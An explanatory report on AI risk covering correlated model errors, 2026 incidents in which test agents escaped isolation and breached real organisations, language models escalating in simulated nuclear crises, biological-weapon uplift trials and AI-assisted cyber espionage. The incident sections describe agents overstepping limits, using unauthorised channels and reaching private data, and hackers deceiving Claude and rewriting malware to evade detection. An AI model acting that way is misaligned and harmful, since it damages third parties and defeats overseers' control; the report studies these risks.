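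Many products now rely on a few companies' AI models, so an outage or a bad update at one of those companies could disrupt many of them at once. Customers could keep a second company's model ready in case of an outage, but a backup is less useful against errors if both models make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different language models make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would give the same wrong answer a third of the time. The actual models did so 60% of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against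 13% for random guessing.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them, which limits the safety developers can gain by combining the best models on the market. Shared errors make it less reliable to use one model to check another's work. A model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

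Copies of one model are worse still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which ten copies of a model made forecasts together. The usual formula for how many independent forecasters such a group is worth is:

independent forecasters ≈ *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of copies and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a value of about 1.4 for ten copies with a correlation of 0.68. Extra copies hardly help, because at that correlation the value cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a gap well within the margin of error.

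The results for different companies' models are harder to interpret. Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even students who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case several good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. That might explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader objection, reporting that estimated excess agreement can virtually disappear depending on what the analyst treats as independent behaviour and which models and questions they include.

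Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants by lottery, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of that 20% may have been poorly suited to the job, and careful human recruiters would have turned many of them down too. But if the models misjudge an applicant, every firm could make the same mistake and reject them.

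There is good evidence that AI models share errors. For example, there are exam questions that every model gets wrong. There is much less evidence about how often a shared error would disable something important, such as 8.5 million computers at once.

### Tight coupling

In 1979 a blockage in a water system started a chain of failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory from the accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

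Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that have two properties. The first is interactive complexity: parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling: each step follows the last with little time or slack. A university is complex, but if a lecture goes wrong there is time to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later small faults will combine and do damage before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding more parts that interact.

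On 1 August 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. According to an order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued the following year, technicians had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated a program that the firm had stopped using years earlier. That program kept sending orders to buy and sell shares because it didn't register that earlier orders had already gone through.

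Knight's staff tried to stop the losses by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too. The firm lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the messages weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them.

Knight's accident stayed mostly inside one firm, but the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 spread through a whole market. American regulators traced it to an automated program selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders' computers bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and led the program to sell faster. Later work has disputed how much of the crash that seller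 caused, and prosecutors charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure.

An automatic safeguard halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling. It worked because all trading in those contracts went through one exchange, which could stop it.

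Critics of Perrow point to organisations that have run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with few disasters, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. Training, rehearsal and a habit of reporting small mistakes seem to help a lot. His theory is also hard to disprove, because a system that has run safely so far might still have its normal accident tomorrow. The theory is most useful as a guide to what to examine when judging whether an AI agent is dangerous, including what it can affect and how quickly a person could stop it, as well as how often it makes mistakes.

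### The agent incidents of 2026

The clearest accidents with present AI systems happened in 2026, when agents being tested got into the computers of real organisations. The earliest known case was in April, and nobody connected it with AI for about three months.

Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack, in practice environments that should have been sealed off from the internet, but a setup mistake left some of them connected. It started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on 21 July. It went through more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and found that three models had each broken into a different organisation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.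 Anthropic had identified all three cases by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three had not noticed anything.

One of these models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It also got into a security company's systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

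OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part between 8 and 13 July, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and communicated with one another through unauthorised channels. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live machines and reached private files and login details. They also caused an outage in OpenAI's own research systems.

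Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it. After an internal investigation, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that it had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. The company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), much as Knight's staff had with their 97 emails.

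In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test and changed something there. Meta blamed a setup mistake by an outside testing firm, and has not named the victim or explained what changed. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. That figure comes from *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a short article on a minor news site, so it needs confirmation. The figure alone doesn't show whether the actions did any harm.

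OpenAI kept finding more cases, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites. Some agents had altered public wiki pages, which other people had to clean up.

The most recent cases come from India, where the government's computer emergency team, Cert-In, issued a warning on 15 October after AI developers told it that models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that one victim was an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi. The agents had been working with data from an American company that used the Noida firm for back-office work, so the accident spread from one country to another through a business relationship.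 An official described the damage as relatively limited. None of the Indian organisations had detected the access.

Unlike Knight Capital's accident, these lasted for days or went unnoticed for months, and they spread because few people were watching rather than because everything happened too fast. Slow accidents leave time to step in, which is partly reassuring, but victims can use that time only if they know something is wrong. Most of these victims found out only because an AI company told them, and a company that had searched its records less thoroughly, or preferred to keep quiet, might not have told them.

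Most of the incidents also happened while developers were testing models, often on hacking tasks. They show that agents can do this kind of damage by accident, but give much less information about how often agents would do it during ordinary tasks, such as booking flights.

### How close did any accident come to a catastrophe?

None of the agent incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone or shut down an essential service. The known harm is exposed data and login details, altered systems, and the cost of investigation and cleanup. That is far below even California's legal threshold for a catastrophe. The accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital did more measurable damage, and neither involved a language model.

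There is no good public estimate of how much worse the incidents could have been. That estimate would depend on what the stolen login details gave access to, how long the agents would have continued, and whether any of the 100 or more organisations ran something that people's lives depend on. Airlines have collected reports of near misses for decades because a near miss can reveal a fault just as a crash can. Without similar information about AI agents, we can't tell whether a wide margin of safety or luck has prevented a disaster so far.

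Counting incidents can't settle the question either. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 41 compromised machines or as the work of 700 agents. The title of Cross's article refers to ten organisations, but its summary lists five known cases at three companies and, separately, AISI's ten test runs. Dates are also unreliable. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, combines the three Anthropic breaches, which happened between April and July, into one record dated 1 September.

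The number of known cases also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's total for April to June was zero until it searched its records in late July. Its three cases in 141,000 runs are a rate of one in 47,000, while AISI's ten in 122 are a rate of about one in twelve. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, perhaps mainly because most of Anthropic's runs never had an open route to the internet. Even a perfect count would rise as more people used agents, just as car crashes increase with traffic.

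A better measure of the trend would be the number of accidents of a given severity per million hours of agent work, from companies that all searched the same way. No such figures exist for the main AI companies. The rise in reported cases during 2026 therefore shows that agents had become capable of causing such accidents and that companies had started looking for them, but not whether an hour of agent work became more or less dangerous.

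### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The accident most likely to cause an immediate catastrophe is one that contributes to a nuclear war. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bad advice from AI could still influence the people deciding, especially in a crisis that leaves them only a few minutes to think.

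In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose their actual one. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

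At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

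No model surrendered or made even a small concession. The most peaceful choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down, and after a tactical strike the opponent reduced its aggression only 18% of the time. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a test without a deadline would have made it look much safer.

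All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because of a rule that Payne had added to imitate human error and technical failure. Each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of being more severe than the player intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the rule turned them into a full-scale attack. At a 10% risk per action, a player who takes ten nuclear actions has about a 65% chance of at least one such accident.

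Reading the 95% as a forecast would be a mistake. Payne's rules reward escalation, since the side that takes the more extreme action in a turn gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. A model that plays to win therefore has a good reason to escalate. In some scenarios, the attacker was also told that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story that came with it. No people played the same game, so it is unknown whether they would have escalated less under these rules. Nobody dies in a game, which may affect how people play it and what kind of text a model produces about it.

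A second experiment gave much milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models advised in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. The models picked from a fixed list of options and answered each question five times. They recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

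GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of model can't explain the whole difference. Some of it comes from the way the results are counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games:

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28

That still leaves a large gap between 28% and GPT-5.2's 64%, which probably comes from Payne's rules and from the way a long confrontation builds as each side reacts to the other. A real crisis is also a sequence of moves, so the low figure for single answers isn't very reassuring on its own.

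Small changes to the question had large effects. Jensen and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, advice to North Korea included a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the United States in the same situations. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares advice in Japanese and English. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

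The inconsistency may be a bigger problem than the average for an officer who might rely on such advice. All five answers to the same question about escalation matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its answers and something non-nuclear in the others. An officer who asked once would see one of those answers, with a short, plausible explanation, and would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

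## How much does present AI help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Present AI could also contribute to mass deaths in a single event, by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Biological weapons are the greater worry because an infection can spread far beyond the place where someone released it. (Whether humanity could fail to recover from even the worst pandemic is a separate question.)

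Wanting such a weapon is a long way from having one. An attacker has to make a plan, get materials and equipment, make the agent, produce enough of it in a usable form and release it effectively, all without getting caught. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance is a product:

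chance of success = chance at the first stage × chance at the second × … × chance at the last

If a chatbot doubles someone's chance of completing one stage of making a weapon, it doubles their overall chance of success. But a person who can't get the materials has no chance, however good the chatbot's advice is.

An early warning about AI concerned only the design stage. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported using a drug-discovery program in reverse, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced 40,000 in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) mentions this result in its account of the present debate. These were predictions, some probably wrong, and nobody made the molecules. The program was also a specialist tool used by professional chemists, so the result is poor evidence about what a chatbot could do for an amateur.

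### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. Those other means include search engines, textbooks, videos and scientific papers. If a chatbot repeats what is already in a library book, it may save the reader an afternoon, but it hasn't given them a new ability. Researchers therefore compare people who have AI and the internet with similar people who have only the internet:

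uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without it

A value of 1 means that AI made no difference.

Evidence that someone used a chatbot to research a weapon does not show that the chatbot made the weapon easier to build. In 2025 police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others were suspected of using chatbots to research a toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. In a 2023 classroom exercise, chatbots gave non-scientists information that could help with a weapon, but the exercise had no comparison group, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

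The same paper describes two early studies that did make the comparison. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with chatbots and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. A study of GPT-4 found no significant effect either. Both studies were small and judged plans, so they couldn't show whether anyone would have managed the practical work. RAND also tested models available in summer 2023.

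### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on practical work comes from a summer 2025 trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

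For eight weeks, participants spent four hours every weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on separate tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless stand-in. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

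Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI completed all three, and so did five people without it. Almost everyone had expected more success and a larger effect:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The measured uplift was therefore 0.79, where a value below 1 means that people did worse with AI. So few people succeeded in either group that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

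Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

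To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. It would be wrong to assume that this advantage multiplies over a whole project. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give:

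1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9

The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32. One likely reason is that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others, with or without AI.

Other results suggest more clearly that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, so the completion rate may understate how much AI could help a patient attacker.

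Even the top of the interval, 2.6, is far below the hundredfold increase in capable people that Hendrycks and colleagues used to illustrate the danger. But that limit applies to mid-2025 models and to amateurs working in this particular way, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

It is also hard to say whether the work was easier or harder in the laboratory than it would be in real life. Participants had equipment and supplies that an attacker would have to find, and they didn't have to hide their work or join the steps into one complete project. But they worked alone for fixed hours and couldn't ask another person for help, while a group of attackers could share the work, seek advice and spend a year on it.

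### Why people do better on paper

Written tests give a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat specialists who had no AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

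The study was small. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better. But an effect this large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the study's design. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

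AI alone often scored higher than novices using it, which suggests that people lose some of the benefit by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. Hong and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their trial. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as how to keep equipment sterile or what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. Heavy AI users did no better than light users at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to make the comparison.

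Missing hands-on skill isn't the whole explanation, though. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. They looked at a task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested wrong ones as well, and went on to use those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, and 12 succeeded:

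12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

So the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The 41% is probably too high as a forecast for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but the reanalysis didn't measure that uplift, since nobody in it used a 2026 model to do the laboratory work.

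In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists go further, arguing that "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

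The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But few people in either group completed the core sequence, so a beginner who learns each technique quickly may still not soon be able to do everything the work requires. Neither the trial nor the written tests covered buying supplies without attracting attention, producing a large quantity of the agent or releasing it, and those stages could still stop someone who had mastered the laboratory work.

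The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial of whether Beam, an AI model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a known virus. Its developers ran the trial, which was small, involved no laboratory work, covered a single virus and produced no statistically significant result. They compared Beam with Kimi K3, another AI model, instead of the internet alone. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether releasing Beam adds to the danger when people can already use Kimi K3. But if every developer compares its new model with the last one released, each model can appear to add little danger while the total keeps growing.

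### What the companies have concluded

Companies that build the leading models test them before release and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. A model reaches OpenAI's relevant threshold, called "High", if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, a report published with the model, OpenAI explained that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold and was taking a precaution. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5. The rating triggered extra safeguards, but it doesn't show that either model had helped, or could help, a novice in practice.

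Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it hadn't reached CB-2. The company called the CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

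Anthropic reached similar verdicts on later models. It treated Claude Opus 5 in July as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and also applied the CB-1 precautions to Claude Sonnet 5.5. In September it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". These verdicts may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Anthropic had changed its policy's threshold for new weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

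A CB-1 verdict is consistent with the laboratory trial because it applies to models about a year newer, and to help for people who may know more than the trial's participants did. It also doesn't mean that any member of the public can get the same help. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its newest model has strong biology safeguards, and only organisations that pass a check can use the less restricted version. The protection this provides depends on how hard the safeguards are to get around and whether other developers release equally capable models without them.

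These are all companies' judgements of their own products. A company has a reason to avoid a high rating, which can lead to expensive safeguards and a restricted launch. But it may also gain from a reputation for caution, or from the impression that its model is extraordinarily powerful. Outsiders can check very little. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's September decision and noted how heavily it depended on tests that need a lot of human labour.

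The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's November decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. But he complained that the company hadn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. A threshold is much less useful if nobody can tell in advance what result would cross it.

### Help for trained people

Most studies so far have tested novices, because AI would be most alarming if it let almost anyone make a weapon. But people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that someone who has studied biology at university can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the subject would mainly gain speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong.

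Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, said in a *Guardian* interview quoted by Digi24 that AI amplifies the expertise of an organisation with laboratories and trained staff rather than removing the need for it. Experts quoted in the same report regard this amplification as the more immediate risk.

In Anthropic's latest tests, teams of specialists had 16 hours to work on one of two research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with a slightly older model.

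No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's output tended to overstate how original its ideas were. The time savings are people's own estimates, and programmers and scientists can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. A randomised trial with trained biologists would be more informative than another trial with beginners.

A smaller proportional gain for trained people could matter more than a larger one for novices, because trained people start with a much better chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a dangerous project and a trained person has a 1 in 100 chance. If AI triples the novice's chance, it adds 2 in 10,000. If it raises the trained person's chance by only half, it adds 50 in 10,000, or 25 times as much. The total danger also depends on how many people in each group would try. There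 are far more novices, but very few people in either group want to kill large numbers of strangers, and AI that speeds up a biologist's work doesn't make the biologist more willing to do so.

States and well-funded groups are different because they can recruit trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. It said it had blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). But some of this work resembled experiments that legitimate laboratories do to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone aren't enough to show what the researchers intended.

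Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, told *The New York Times* that the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk was "relatively limited", according to the Greek news site Enikos. He thought this could change with AI models trained directly on biological data, which can already design working viruses that have never existed in nature. Someone would still have to judge and build those designs, so for now such models are likely to help trained scientists far more than beginners.

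## What do criminals and hostile states already do with AI?

Criminals and spies can use AI to do harm without a laboratory. One attack could disable something that millions of people depend on, such as a power grid, a water supply, hospitals or a payment system. The damage from smaller crimes, such as fraud, adds up as they are repeated.

Hackers could disrupt essential services long before chatbots existed. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, locked computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The question for this report is whether AI makes such attacks more frequent or more severe.

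### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

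It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from exploring a network to breaking in and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by deceiving it about who they were and what the work was for.

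Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it came out. They objected that the company hadn't published technical traces, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, that would let other investigators check it. They also pointed out that hackers had automated much of their work for years. A simple scanning program can test thousands of computers on its own, so a high percentage of automated work doesn't by itself show that anything has changed. Outsiders couldn't verify the more important claim, that Claude decided what to try next.

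Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because it urged security teams to adopt AI for defence and sells AI to them. But it was admitting that its own product had helped foreign spies, and a company seems unlikely to invent that. The broad outline is probably right, but the 80% to 90% figure is best treated as one company's estimate.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It's easier to check than the earlier account because it includes technical traces for several cases.

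One Russian-speaking spy targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The spy stole software from a maker of drone vision systems, copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. When security products detected the spy's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. In July, Microsoft had independently described part of this operation, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi.

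A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations, including companies in energy, health care and finance. Its AI agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group broke into a retailer and an education company, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

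Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They broke into one software supplier and through it took data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

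These were thefts, and none is known to have cut off anybody's electricity, water, medical care or money. The one that came closest was an attack on an energy company, in which the criminals claimed they could remotely control how much power customers' electric car chargers drew. Switching enough chargers at once could in principle strain a local grid, but there is no sign the criminals tried.

A theft can still lead to something worse, because a spy who can read files on a power company's network may later be able to interfere with its equipment. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), another Anthropic study, says that the 2025 espionage group compromised "critical infrastructure targets". It doesn't name them, and many governments use that term for banks and telephone companies as well as power stations.

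### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI, the UK government's AI testing body, measures how far AI models can get in a cyberattack on their own. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

No model finished it until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Later results are in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*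 (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | When tested or reported (2026) | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 2 at first, 3 in a later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 |
| Best result from any model | By August | 7 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds 6 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and one that succeeds 3 times could have a rate from about 7% to 65%. But the rise from no successes to several, across models from different companies, is too consistent to be luck.

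Kimi K3's single success matters because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model. Once that happens, no company can watch how people use it or ban those who misuse it. UK AISI and CAISI also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But it was much weaker than the best American models at writing code that exploits a known flaw. On a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

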